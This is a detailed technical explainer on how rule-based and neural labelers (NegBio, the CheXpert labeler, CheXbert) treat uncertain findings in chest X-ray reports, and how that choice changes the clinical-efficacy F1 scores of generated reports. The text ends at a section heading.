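# How chest X-ray report labelers treat uncertain findings, and how that changes the F1 scores of generated reports

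## How a generated chest X-ray report gets a clinical-efficacy score

Chest X-ray report generation systems write the report that a radiologist would give for a chest radiograph. Researchers judge these systems largely by an automatic score, the clinical-efficacy F1. A program called a labeler marks which of 14 findings the generated report and the radiologist's own report (the reference report) each contain, and the score measures how closely the two sets of marks agree. Radiologists often hedge, and labelers have a separate mark for a finding that may or may not be present. F1 has no category for uncertain findings, so whoever computes the score has to decide how to count them.

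### The report and the task

Radiologists write their reports in titled sections. The *indication* gives the reason for the examination. The *findings* section describes what the image shows, both normal and abnormal, and the *impression* summarizes the points that matter most for the patient's care. In a sample report on the MIMIC website, the findings section is seven sentences long and covers the heart, both lungs, the spine and the absence of a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). The impression is just "Large left pleural effusion", meaning a large amount of fluid around the left lung.

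Many systems generate only the findings section of a report. Microsoft's MAIRA-1 (Hyland, Bannur and colleagues, 2023), for example, writes it from one frontal image and the indication, if there is one. Other groups generate the impression, or both sections, and this choice changes the scores enough that Hyland and colleagues say the results can't be compared. They also point out that, unlike an ordinary image caption, which names what is in the picture, a chest X-ray report must also establish what is absent, for instance that inserting a central venous line did not cause a pneumothorax.

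### Why word overlap gave way to labels

Early evaluations used metrics from machine translation and summarization. BLEU measures how many of the generated text's short word sequences also occur in the reference, ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in order, and METEOR aligns the texts word by word. All three reward similar wording, but similarly worded radiology findings can have opposite meanings. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2019) observed in *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation* that if the reference reads "no pleural effusion", a word-overlap metric gives "mild pleural effusion" a higher score than an unrelated sentence or no sentence at all.

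In their experiments, a text model that produced plausible report prose without ever seeing an image scored 0.272 on ROUGE on MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of reports. The systems that did see the image scored between 0.244 and 0.307. They also tuned a system to maximize CIDEr, another word-overlap score. That system had the highest CIDEr and BLEU scores of all, but its label accuracy was 0.834, barely above the 0.828 achieved by labeling every patient free of disease.

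Word-overlap scores are also sensitive to trivial details such as capitalization. *Interactive and Explainable Region-guided Radiology Report Generation* (Tanida et al., 2023) found that lowercasing the reference reports raised its system's BLEU-4 from 0.126 to 0.135 but did not change its label-based scores.

Liu and colleagues therefore compared labels as well as words. *Generating Radiology Reports via Memory-driven Transformer* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2020) reported precision, recall and F1 on such labels as "clinical efficacy (CE) metrics". Papers also call the same score "CheXpert F1" or "CheXbert F1", after the labelers.

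### The 14 observations

Most of this work uses two datasets. One of them, CheXpert, contains 224,316 chest radiographs of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) built a labeler of the same name to extract 14 observations from the accompanying reports. Later labelers and scores kept that list.

MIMIC-CXR contains 377,110 chest X-ray images from 227,835 studies done at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016. Each study includes the free-text report that a radiologist wrote during routine care (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019, *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*). Report-generation papers commonly score their systems on all or part of the dataset's official test split, which contains 3,269 studies from 293 patients.

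Twelve of the 14 observations are abnormalities, and the other two are Support Devices and No Finding. The table defines each in plain language and gives the share of studies in CheXpert's training set that Irvin and colleagues' labeler marked positive or uncertain.

| Observation | Rough meaning | Positive (%) | Uncertain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | Partial collapse of a lung | 15.6 | 15.7 |
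| Cardiomegaly | Enlarged heart | 12.3 | 3.5 |
| Consolidation | Lung tissue filled with fluid or pus instead of air | 6.8 | 12.8 |
| Edema | Excess fluid in the lungs | 26.1 | 6.2 |
| Pleural Effusion | Fluid between lung and chest wall | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| Enlarged Cardiomediastinum | Widened outline of the heart and central chest | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Lung Opacity | Area of lung that looks whiter than it should | 49.4 | 2.3 |
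| Lung Lesion | Nodule or mass | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Pneumonia | Lung infection | 2.4 | 8.3 |
| Pneumothorax | Air between lung and chest wall | 9.2 | 1.4 |
| Pleural Other | Thickening or scarring, mostly of the lung's lining | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Fracture | Broken bone | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| Support Devices | Tubes, lines, pacemakers | 56.4 | 0.5 |
| No Finding | None of the abnormalities | 8.9 | 0.0 |

The first five rows (atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion) often get a separate score. Irvin and colleagues chose them as the "competition tasks" for their dataset for their clinical importance and prevalence, and report-generation papers adopted the subset. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) still uses it, giving one F1 for all 14 observations and another for these five.

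### The four labels

For every observation the labeler gives the whole report one of four labels, even where the report holds several mentions of it (a mention is one phrase that names the observation). The documentation of the labeled version of MIMIC-CXR, by Johnson, Lungren and colleagues (2024), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG*, supplies the codes and most of these examples:

- **Positive** (1.0): "A large pleural effusion" makes Pleural Effusion positive.
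- **Negative** (0.0): "No pneumothorax" makes Pneumothorax negative.
- **Uncertain** (−1.0): "The cardiac size cannot be evaluated" makes Cardiomegaly uncertain.
- **Blank** (an empty cell): a report that consists only of "No pneumothorax" leaves Fracture blank, because it does not mention fractures at all.

The uncertain label covers two different situations. Sometimes the radiologist is unsure. One MIMIC-CXR report attributes some opacities to possible atelectasis and adds that "superimposed infection cannot be excluded". *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) shows both Atelectasis and Pneumonia as uncertain for this report. In other cases the radiologist may be sure, but the wording doesn't tell the reader whether the finding is present. "The cardiac contours are stable" means that they have not changed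 since the last image, so the heart could be normal or enlarged.

Unlike the other labels, No Finding is never uncertain. The CheXpert labeler marks it positive only when no abnormality is positive or uncertain, so a single uncertain mention of pneumonia is enough to prevent that.

### From labels to a score

With the labels defined, the computation has four steps.

1. Run the same labeler over each generated report and its reference report. The two texts should be the same section. MIMIC-CXR comes with ready-made labels, but its makers took them from the impression wherever a report had one, so an evaluator who scores generated findings has to label the reference findings afresh.
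2. Apply a mapping, the rule that turns the four labels into two classes, positive and not positive. Positive labels go into the first class, and negative and blank labels usually share the second.
3. Compare the two reports observation by observation. If both are positive, that is a true positive (TP). If only the generated report is positive, it is a false positive (FP), and if only the reference report is, a false negative (FN).
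4. Add up the counts and compute the score.

Precision is the share of the generated report's positives that the reference report confirms. Recall is the share of the reference report's positives that the generated report contains. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either of them is low:

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × Precision × Recall / (Precision + Recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

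These formulas leave out cases where neither report is positive by design, because most observations are absent from most reports. In Liu and colleagues' test, declaring every patient healthy gave an accuracy of 0.828, but it would give an F1 of zero on the abnormalities. However, because negative and blank share a class, a generated report that never mentions pneumothorax scores the same as one that correctly rules it out, even though ruling it out may have been the reason for the X-ray.

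### Micro, macro and example-based averages

Three common methods combine the results for a test set's many reports and several observations into one number. Suppose a score covers three observations and four pairs of reports, with no uncertain labels.

| Pair | Positive in the reference report | Positive in the generated report | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pleural Effusion, Cardiomegaly | Pleural Effusion, Cardiomegaly | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
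| 2 | Pleural Effusion | Pleural Effusion | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Pleural Effusion, Pneumothorax | Pleural Effusion | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Cardiomegaly | Pleural Effusion | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |

**Micro-F1** pools all the counts first. The totals are 4 true positives, 1 false positive and 2 false negatives, so precision is 4/5, recall is 4/6, and F1 is 8/11, or 0.73.

**Macro-F1** is the average of the F1 scores for each observation. Pleural Effusion has 3 true positives and 1 false positive, so its F1 is 0.86. Cardiomegaly has 1 true positive and 1 false negative, so its F1 is 0.67. The system missed the only pneumothorax, so the F1 for that observation is 0. The average is 0.51.

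**Example-based F1** computes an F1 for each pair of reports, as in the last column, and averages those. The result is 0.67.

So the same four reports score 0.73, 0.51 or 0.67. Common observations dominate micro-F1, while macro-F1 gives rare and common observations equal weight. Liu and colleagues warn that this makes macro-F1 noisy, because the F1 for a rare observation can depend on a handful of reports. With uncertain labels counted as negative, MAIRA-1 scored a micro-F1 of 55.7 and a macro-F1 of 38.6 out of 100 over the 14 observations. Its F1 was 84.5 for Support Devices, which was positive in 41% of the test cases, and 11.9 for Enlarged Cardiomediastinum, which was positive in 8%.

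Example-based F1 is undefined for a pair in which neither report has a positive label, because the formula gives zero divided by zero. If we add such a pair to the example as a fifth, the average is 0.73 when the evaluator sets that pair's F1 to 1 and 0.53 when the evaluator sets it to 0. Micro-F1 and macro-F1 do not change. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026) had 12 such pairs out of 970 and set their F1 to 1.

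Papers report these averages in various combinations. *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives micro-F1 over five observations, micro-F1 over 14 and example-based F1 over 14.

All of these scores measure agreement with a reference report, not whether the generated report is right about the patient. Kontogeorgis and colleagues compared such scores with the judgments of two radiologists, who checked 970 generated reports, ten for each of 97 studies, against the images and decided whether each was clinically acceptable. Averaged by study, the label-based F1 had a rank correlation of −0.126 with their judgments (95% confidence interval −0.339 to 0.093), so there was no sign that a higher F1 went with a better report. The correlation was 0.273 for BLEU and 0.700 for GREEN, a newer metric that counts clinically significant errors.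 Part of the problem was the reference reports, 30 of which the radiologists also found unacceptable. The result comes from one model on one dataset, and it concerns how well F1 sorts individual studies, not how well it ranks systems over a whole test set. It is still a good reason not to read clinical-efficacy F1 as a measure of clinical quality.

### Four labels in, two classes out

Unlike the worked example, real reports produce uncertain labels. In CheXpert, the labeler marked Consolidation uncertain nearly twice as often as positive, and Pneumonia more than three times as often. When a reference report reads "superimposed infection cannot be excluded" and the generated report asserts pneumonia, the pair is a true positive if uncertain counts as positive and a false positive if it counts as negative. The F1 formula does not specify how to reduce the labeler's four labels to two classes,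 so the evaluator has to choose. Tanida and colleagues found that two earlier papers had made opposite choices, and they had to score their system under each paper's rule to compare it with both.

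## How NegBio and the CheXpert labeler classify a hedged phrase

A mapping changes only the labels marked uncertain. If a radiologist writes that consolidation "cannot be entirely excluded" but the labeler doesn't detect the hedge and marks Consolidation positive, the finding counts as positive under every mapping.

NegBio and the CheXpert labeler both detect hedges with hand-written rules. NegBio is older and comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The CheXpert labeler analyzes sentences the same way, but it finds mentions differently, has more rules and applies them in a different order.

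### Dependency parses

Earlier programs looked for words such as "no" or "clear" near the finding. The first version of NegEx, a widely used program of this type, looked only five words ahead. In "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", "effusion" is too far from "clear", so NegEx missed the negation. Later versions searched to the end of the sentence, which can be too far. *NegBio* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a patient who is "not terribly cooperative and he is difficult to keep focused". NegEx applies "not" to both halves, so it also marks the difficulty as absent.

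NegBio relies on grammar instead of distance. A parser turns each sentence into a dependency graph, in which every word is a node and arrows connect the words that belong together grammatically. Each arrow runs from one word (the governor) to a word that depends on it (the dependent), and has a label for the type of relation. These are the main arrows in "Lungs are clear of acute infiltrates or pleural effusion":

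| Governor | Relation | Dependent |
|---|---|---|
| clear | subject | Lungs |
| clear | "of" (`nmod:of`) | infiltrates |
| clear | "of" (`nmod:of`) | effusion |
| infiltrates | "or" | effusion |
| effusion | adjective | pleural |

"Effusion" is six words away from "clear" in the sentence but only one arrow away in the graph, because NegBio uses a converter that repeats the "of" relation for every item in a list. In *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) used an early form of the same rules to label 108,948 chest X-rays. They show that a single "clear of" rule catches all three findings in the phrase that NegEx got wrong.

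### How NegBio works

NegBio processes a report in four steps.

1. **Find the findings.** MetaMap, a program that matches text to a large medical vocabulary, marks each mention of 14 types of finding. These are not the 14 CheXpert observations. They include emphysema, fibrosis and hernia, for example, but not fractures or support devices.
2. **Parse the sentences.** The NLTK toolkit splits the report into sentences and words. The Bllip parser, in a version trained on biomedical text, analyzes each sentence, and a converter from Stanford turns the result into a dependency graph.
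3. **Match the patterns.** NegBio starts from the head word of the mention, such as "effusion" in "pleural effusion", and compares the graph around it with a list of patterns for negation and uncertainty.
4. **Assign the label.** A match makes the finding negative or uncertain, depending on the pattern. Findings without a match remain positive.

The *Negation Detection* page in the documentation for RadText, a toolkit that includes NegBio, explains the pattern notation. Empty braces, `{}`, stand for any word, which here is the head word of the finding. `A < B` means A depends on B, and `A > B` means A governs B. The name of a relation can follow `<` or `>`. A `lemma` is the dictionary form of a word, so `exclude` also matches "excluded".

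| Example | Pattern | In words |
|---|---|---|
| "There is no pneumonia or pneumothorax" | `{} > {lemma:/no/}` | "No" depends on the finding |
| "Lungs are clear of acute infiltrates or pleural effusion" | `{} <nmod:of {lemma:/clear/}` | The finding depends on "clear" through "of" |
| "Definite infiltrate is not excluded" | `{} < ({lemma:/exclude/} > neg {word:/not/})` | The finding depends on "exclude", and so does "not" |

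The first pattern is simplified from sample output in *Radiology Text Analysis System (RadText)* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2022). It marks pneumothorax as negative, and the second pattern marks both the infiltrates and the effusion as negative.

In the third, "infiltrate" and "not" are separate branches that meet at "exclude", so the pattern has to check both. A rule that looked only for "exclude" could not distinguish "infiltrate is excluded" from "infiltrate is not excluded". Peng and colleagues don't state which label this pattern assigns, but the sentence would fit their definition of an uncertain finding as one in an equivocal or hypothetical statement.

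### NegBio's results

Peng and colleagues tested how well the whole system extracts positive findings when either NegBio or NegEx filters MetaMap's output. They wrote the patterns using 80% of OpenI, a public collection of 3,851 reports, and tested on the other 20%. They also tested on ChestX-ray, a set of 900 reports that two experts annotated for the study, without adjusting the patterns for it.

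| Method | OpenI precision | OpenI recall | OpenI F1 | ChestX-ray precision | ChestX-ray recall | ChestX-ray F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMap alone | 13.8 | 85.7 | 23.8 | 72.3 | 95.7 | 82.4 |
| MetaMap and NegEx | 77.2 | 84.6 | 80.7 | 82.8 | 95.5 | 88.7 |
| MetaMap and NegBio | 89.8 | 85.0 | 87.3 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 94.4 |

Almost all of the improvement is in precision. MetaMap marks a finding whether the radiologist asserts it or rules it out, so any marked finding that should not count as positive is a false positive unless the next step removes it.

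Switching off NegBio's uncertainty rules lowered its F1 by a relative 7.4% on OpenI and 2.5% on ChestX-ray, which works out to scores of about 80.8 and 92.0. Without those rules, NegBio is no better than NegEx on OpenI. It is still about three points ahead on ChestX-ray, presumably because its negation rules are better too.

These results show that removing hedged findings from the positives helps. They don't show how often NegBio's uncertain labels are right, because the annotators marked only positive findings in both datasets. NegBio therefore gets the same score whether it labels a hedged finding negative or uncertain.

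Peng and colleagues also tested negation separately. On radiology reports from the BioScope collection, NegBio had an F1 of 95.9 and NegEx had 82.3. On general clinical notes, the two were nearly equal, at 93.3 and 93.1.

Some of NegBio's errors come from the Bllip parser, which the CheXpert labeler also uses. Radiologists often write long noun phrases without a verb, such as "No definite pleural effusion seen, no typical findings of pulmonary edema", and the parser does not handle these accurately. If the parser's graph of a sentence is wrong, a correct rule can fail to match.

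### The CheXpert labeler's first stage: finding mentions

Irvin and colleagues' CheXpert labeler extracts mentions of observations from a report, classifies each mention, and then combines the results into one label per observation.

The CheXpert labeler's first stage finds mentions of each observation using a long list of phrases compiled by several radiologists. The list for pneumothorax, for instance, includes the plural "pneumothoraces" and the abbreviation "ptx". The labeler uses these lists instead of MetaMap, which performed poorly on the Stanford reports used to develop it. On 1,000 Stanford reports, the labeler's F1 for finding mentions was 0.973 for cardiomegaly and 0.992 for pneumonia, against 0.647 and 0.660 for the NIH's labeler.

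A labeler that uses a list of phrases misses wording that isn't on the list. In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) compared the CheXpert labeler with their own neural network and gave examples of the labeler's mistakes. The labeler left Cardiomegaly blank for "Heart is mildly enlarged" because its list contains "the heart" and "heart size" but not "heart" by itself. It also left Cardiomegaly blank when a report misspelled the word as "cariomegaly".

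The list also contains neutral phrases such as "heart size." The labeler treats this phrase as a mention of cardiomegaly, and the second stage determines whether the heart is enlarged.

### The second stage: three phases of rules

In the second stage, the labeler compares each mention with three groups of rules, in this order:

1. **Pre-negation uncertainty.** If a rule matches, the mention is uncertain.
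2. **Negation.** If a rule matches, the mention is negative.
3. **Post-negation uncertainty.** If a rule matches, the mention is uncertain.

If nothing matches in any of the phases, the mention is positive.

The first phase handles hedges that contain a negation, such as "cannot exclude pneumothorax". The labeler's negation rule for "exclude" followed by a finding also matches this phrase. If the labeler applied that rule first, it would label the pneumothorax negative, so it checks for "cannot exclude" beforehand. It checks for other hedges in the third phase, where they affect the label only if no negation rule has matched.

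The labeler in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) orders its rules differently, letting an applicable negation override an uncertainty cue in the same sentence. *German CheXpert Chest X-ray Radiology Report Labeler* (2023) replaces the English grammar rules with a search for negation and uncertainty phrases within a set number of words of the mention, but still labels a mention positive by default.

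That default has a large effect on the results. The CheXpert labeler does not need any evidence that a finding is present, only a mention that none of its rules match, so a gap in the rules for negation or uncertainty produces a false positive. Smit and colleagues found several:

- "No evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" made Fracture positive.
- "Interval removal of PICC lines" (a type of catheter) made Support Devices positive.
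- "Heart size is slightly larger but still within normal range" made Cardiomegaly positive.

They chose these examples to show what the labeler gets wrong, so the examples illustrate types of error and not how common they are.

### The third stage: one label per observation

When a report's mentions of an observation have different labels, the CheXpert labeler combines them by a fixed order of priority:

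- At least one positive mention makes the observation positive.
- With no positive mention and at least one uncertain mention, the observation is uncertain.
- If all the mentions are negative, the observation is negative.
- If there are no mentions, the observation is blank.

Suppose an impression reads: "Right lower lobe consolidation. Density at the left base may represent consolidation. No consolidation in the upper lobes."

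| Mention of consolidation | Matching rule | Label of the mention |
|---|---|---|
| Right lower lobe | None | Positive |
| Left base | Uncertainty ("may represent") | Uncertain |
| Upper lobes | Negation ("no") | Negative |

The label for Consolidation is positive. Without the first sentence, the label would be uncertain, and with only the last sentence, it would be negative.

The order makes sense clinically, since a patient with consolidation in one lobe has consolidation. But the label does not record the finding's location or the doubt about the left base. A generated report that asserts consolidation only at the left base would get the same label as this one, and the pair would count as a true positive.

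Because of this order, one misclassified mention can also override a correct one. In an example from Smit and colleagues, a report first says that an earlier pneumonia "is completely resolved" and later adds "No acute pneumonia". The labeler marked Pneumonia positive. It evidently had no rule for "resolved", so it classified the first mention as positive by default, and the later negative mention could not change the result.

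The labeler made a similar error on a report that rules out a pneumothorax and then attributes a dark area to emphysema "rather than representing a pneumothorax". It marked the second mention positive, even though that mention is further evidence against a pneumothorax. Without the second mention, the report would probably have been labeled correctly.

### The rule for No Finding

The labeler marks No Finding positive if none of the 12 abnormalities is positive or uncertain, and leaves it blank otherwise.

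A sample report from Irvin and colleagues describes a pattern in the lungs that "can be seen with an atypical infection or chronic fibrotic change". The pattern makes Lung Opacity positive. "Infection" counts as a mention of pneumonia, and the report gives it as one of two explanations, so Pneumonia is uncertain. Old rib fractures make Fracture positive. The report rules out four other observations, and the remaining seven, including No Finding, are blank. The opacity, the possible pneumonia and the fractures would each have prevented a positive No Finding on their own.

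Support Devices is not one of the 12 abnormalities, so a report that mentions only a pacemaker is positive for both Support Devices and No Finding. The rule also depends on the labeler finding every abnormality. If "Heart is mildly enlarged" were the only abnormality in a report, the labeler would leave Cardiomegaly blank and mark No Finding positive.

### "Cannot exclude" in the two systems

Peng and colleagues list "Findings cannot exclude increasing pleural effusions" among NegBio's errors. They read "cannot exclude" as a double negation, so they consider the effusions positive. NegBio had no rules for double negation, which they call an open challenge, and missed the effusions. The test covered only positive findings, so either a negative or an uncertain label would have counted as this error, and Peng and colleagues don't say which one NegBio gave.

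Irvin and colleagues think the same construction expresses doubt, and their pre-negation rule labels "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as uncertain. The two teams therefore differ both in their rules and in which label they consider correct.

Irvin and colleagues' interpretation is more convincing, because a radiologist who cannot exclude a pneumothorax has not said that there is one. Peng and colleagues' example is less clear, because "increasing" suggests that the patient already had effusions and that only their growth is in doubt. In that case, positive is the right label because the effusions were already present, not because two negatives make a positive.

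The CheXpert labeler's rule for "cannot be excluded" covers only some versions of the phrase. In the MIMIC-CXR report from the previous section, "superimposed infection cannot be excluded" led the labeler to mark Pneumonia uncertain. In one of Smit and colleagues' examples, the report says that an opacity probably represents atelectasis, "although consolidation cannot be entirely excluded". No rule matched, so the labeler marked Consolidation positive. The main difference in wording is "entirely".

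An evaluator who counts uncertain labels as negative may therefore assume that no hedged finding counts as positive, but this one still does.

### Other common hedges

The table shows how the CheXpert labeler classifies several other phrases. The last column gives the correct label, according to the paper that published the example.

| Wording | Observation | Labeler's label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
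| "The possibility of supervening consolidation would be impossible to exclude" | Consolidation | Positive | Uncertain |
| "may represent mild interstitial pulmonary edema" | Edema | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| "may represent air space pulmonary edema versus infection" | Edema | Positive | Uncertain |
| "could well reflect regions of consolidation" | Consolidation | Positive | Uncertain |
| Opacities that "are suspicious for aspiration" | Lung Opacity | Uncertain | Positive |
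| "No findings concerning for pulmonary edema or pneumonia" | Edema | Uncertain | Negative |
| "heart size is stable" | Cardiomegaly | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| "Unchanged size and aspect of the cardiac silhouette" | Cardiomegaly | Positive | Uncertain |

The labeler is right in only two of the eight rows, "may represent mild interstitial pulmonary edema" and "heart size is stable". Both are Irvin and colleagues' own examples of the uncertain label. The six rows it gets wrong are examples from Smit and colleagues.

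*Hesitation is defeat?* (Manzo and Ive, 2025) gives "possibly" as a typical example of the explicit uncertainty markers that rule-based labelers can recognize. According to the paper, these labelers often miss doubt that a report implies without a marker, and they can't distinguish between types of uncertainty. They can also misclassify a sentence that has explicit markers. The sentence in the first row of the table contains both "possibility" and "impossible to exclude", but the labeler marked the consolidation positive.

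Irvin and colleagues use "may represent" to illustrate the uncertain label. However, Smit and colleagues report that no uncertainty rule matched a longer sentence that used the phrase and offered two explanations, edema "versus" infection. The rules depend on the sentence's structure as well as its words, so a labeler can recognize a hedge in one sentence and miss the same hedge in another.

Peng and colleagues treat "suspicious pneumothorax" as uncertain, and there the adjective describes the finding in doubt. In "opacities, which given the clinical history are suspicious for aspiration", it describes opacities that the radiologist can see. The doubt concerns their cause, but the labeler applied it to the opacities themselves. This error turns an asserted finding into an uncertain one, which is the opposite of most of the other errors.

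The labeler misclassified a negated use of the similar phrase "concerning for". It marked edema as uncertain in "No findings concerning for pulmonary edema or pneumonia", which rules edema out. Either an uncertainty rule matched in the first phase, before the labeler checked for negation, or none of the negation rules fit the sentence.

"Heart size is stable" leaves open whether the heart is enlarged, as does "the cardiac contours are stable" in the previous section, so Irvin and colleagues want it labeled uncertain. When another radiologist called the cardiac silhouette "unchanged", the labeler found a mention of the heart but no matching rule, so it labeled the mention positive.

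In a third report, "Normal heart size, mediastinal and hilar contours are unchanged in appearance", the labeler marked Enlarged Cardiomediastinum negative, although Smit and colleagues consider this uncertain too. It may have applied "normal" to the contours as well as the heart. The labeler can therefore mark a statement that nothing has changed as uncertain, positive or negative, depending on the radiologist's wording.

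### How much the choice between the two labelers matters

The name "NegBio" can refer to more than one setup. According to its documentation, MetaMap has been optional since version 1.0, and the package can also run the CheXpert method with CheXpert's phrase lists and rules. For MIMIC-CXR, Johnson and colleagues ran both NegBio and the CheXpert labeler on the reports but gave NegBio the CheXpert phrase lists, so the two sets of labels start from the same mentions and differ only in how the labelers classify them.

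With that setup, the two labelers usually agree. Manzo and Ive compared them on edema, which they chose partly because the labelers were less consistent there. The labelers disagreed on about 3.6% of the 65,833 studies with an edema label, and on about 4.2% of those in the test split. The CheXpert labeler gave 5% to 7% more uncertain labels than NegBio.

The two labelers can agree and both be wrong, because they use the same phrase lists and the same kind of parse. In the test split, the CheXpert labeler marked edema uncertain in 289 of 1,277 studies (22.6%). For edema, the choice of how to count uncertain labels affects about five times as many reference labels as the choice between the two labelers.

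## How CheXbert labels hedged phrases, and how accurate the labelers are

CheXbert is a neural network that Smit and colleagues trained on labeled reports, so it learned which wording goes with which label instead of following hand-written rules. It recognizes several hedges that the CheXpert labeler misses. It is harder to establish how often its uncertain labels are right, because the published tests use different reference labels and some don't score the uncertain label.

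### One network with 14 outputs

CheXbert is a version of BERT, a Google language model that processes each word using the words before and after it. CheXbert labels a report in four steps.

1. The program splits the report into tokens (words or parts of words) and puts a marker in front of them. The limit is 512 tokens, and only 3 of 190,460 impressions in the CheXpert dataset were longer than that.
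2. BERT turns every token into a list of numbers that depends on the rest of the text. The list for the opening marker serves as a summary of the whole report.
3. Fourteen small output layers, called heads, each receive this summary. For 13 of the observations, the head computes one score each for positive, negative, uncertain and blank. The head for No Finding has only two scores, positive and blank.
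4. The label with the highest score becomes the report's label for that observation.

Training adjusts about 110 million numbers in the network, called parameters, and only about 40,000 of them are in the heads. All 14 observations share the rest, so those shared parameters hold almost everything CheXbert has learned about hedging.

The CheXpert labeler has a fixed rule that one positive mention of a finding outweighs any number of uncertain ones. CheXbert doesn't look for individual mentions, so it follows this rule only as far as it has learned to from its training labels. The CheXpert labeler also never marks No Finding positive when Pneumonia is uncertain. CheXbert could, because it predicts the two labels with separate heads and nothing in its design rules out that combination.

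### Two stages of training

Smit and colleagues trained CheXbert mostly on labels from the CheXpert labeler, which are free, and added only a few from radiologists because those are expensive. They started from BlueBERT, a BERT model that other researchers had trained on biomedical abstracts and clinical notes.

In the first stage, the network learned to reproduce the CheXpert labeler's output for the 190,460 impressions, with 15% held back to check its progress. It reached an F1 of 0.977 against the labeler's output.

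The second stage used 1,000 reports, also from Stanford, that two radiologists had labeled by consensus. Smit and colleagues trained CheXbert on 750 of them and used the other 250 to choose the best version of the network. They doubled the set by backtranslation, in which a program translated each report into German and back to produce a paraphrase with the same labels. For example, "Multiple right-sided rib fractures" became "several rib fractures of the right side".

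Backtranslation also introduces errors. A physician compared 100 reports with their paraphrases and found that 60 kept the full meaning, 26 had minor errors and 14 had changed or lost something major. In one published example, backtranslation kept the hedge in "may represent atelectasis versus consolidation" but turned "atelectasis" into "ateltasia". If a paraphrase lost its hedge but kept the "uncertain" label, it would train the network to label an asserted finding as uncertain.

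Smit and colleagues tested different combinations of these components on 687 MIMIC-CXR reports, which came from a hospital that provided none of the training labels.

| Labeler | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Network trained on radiologists' labels only | 0.705 |
| CheXpert labeler | 0.743 |
| Network trained on the CheXpert labeler's output only | 0.755 |
| Network trained on both | 0.775 |
| The same, with backtranslation | 0.795 |
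| The same, starting from BlueBERT (CheXbert) | 0.798 |
| A second radiologist | 0.805 |

The paraphrases helped in spite of their errors. BlueBERT added almost nothing once the other ingredients were in place.

Surprisingly, the network in the third row scored slightly higher than the CheXpert labeler, even though it was trained only on that labeler's output. It labeled Consolidation uncertain in the report with the phrase "cannot be entirely excluded", where the labeler had no matching rule. A plausible explanation is that the network's training data included many similar phrases labeled uncertain, so the extra word "entirely" made little difference.

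CheXbert also wrongly labeled "mild cardiomegaly" as uncertain, along with "acute and/or chronic pulmonary edema", where "and/or" refers to the type of edema, not its presence. The CheXpert labeler got both right.

### Hedges that CheXbert labels differently

Smit and colleagues published examples from the MIMIC-CXR reports in which CheXbert agreed with the radiologist and the CheXpert labeler did not. These are the ones that involve the uncertain label.

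| Wording | Observation | CheXpert labeler | CheXbert |
|---|---|---|---|
| "could well reflect regions of consolidation" | Consolidation | Positive | Uncertain |
| "The possibility of supervening consolidation would be impossible to exclude" | Consolidation | Positive | Uncertain |
| "it might be difficult to distinguish atelectasis from pneumonia" | Atelectasis | Positive | Uncertain |
| "Unchanged size and aspect of the cardiac silhouette" | Cardiomegaly | Positive | Uncertain |
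| Mediastinal contours that "are unchanged in appearance" | Enlarged Cardiomediastinum | Negative | Uncertain |
| Opacities that "are suspicious for aspiration" | Lung Opacity | Uncertain | Positive |
| "No findings concerning for pulmonary edema or pneumonia" | Edema | Uncertain | Negative |

The radiologist hedges almost everything in the third row's report, describing "a suggestion of some new opacification", calling the observations "far from certain" and suggesting a CT scan. None of the CheXpert labeler's uncertainty rules matched, so the labeler marked Atelectasis as positive by default.

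The two "unchanged" rows contain no hedge in the ordinary sense, but CheXbert still labels them uncertain.

In the last two rows, the CheXpert labeler marks the finding as uncertain and CheXbert does not. Switching from the CheXpert labeler to CheXbert is therefore likely to change some positive labels to uncertain and some uncertain labels to positive or negative.

These differences can change a score even when two reports mean the same thing. Suppose a reference report contains the phrase in the first row, and the generated report describes an opacity that "may represent consolidation". The CheXpert labeler would mark the reference positive and, assuming its rule for "may represent" matches, the generated report uncertain. If uncertain counts as negative, the result is a false negative. If CheXbert labels both phrases uncertain, their labels match however uncertain is counted.

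All seven rows are cases that CheXbert got right, chosen to illustrate its strengths. They don't show how often it is right.

### No rules to look up

When the CheXpert labeler misclassifies a phrase, a programmer can find the missing rule and add it. This isn't possible with CheXbert. Smit and colleagues call their explanations of its labels speculative, including their suggestion that the word "possibility" led it to the uncertain label in the second row. The only way to find out how CheXbert treats a hedge is to run it on reports that contain it.

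On one processor core, CheXbert labeled the 190,460 impressions in about 3.7 hours, compared with 36 hours for the CheXpert labeler. With a graphics card, CheXbert took 18 minutes.

The CheXbert weights available for download are not those of the model in the CheXbert paper, according to *Can Rule-Based Insights Enhance LLMs for Radiology Report Classification?* (Fytas, Breger and colleagues, 2024). The public version had additional training on hand-labeled MIMIC-CXR reports. Nobody has specified which ones, so they may include some of the 687 test reports. The published 0.798 therefore doesn't strictly apply to the downloadable version, and testing that version on the same 687 reports could overstate its accuracy.

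### Uncertain labels at Stanford and in Boston

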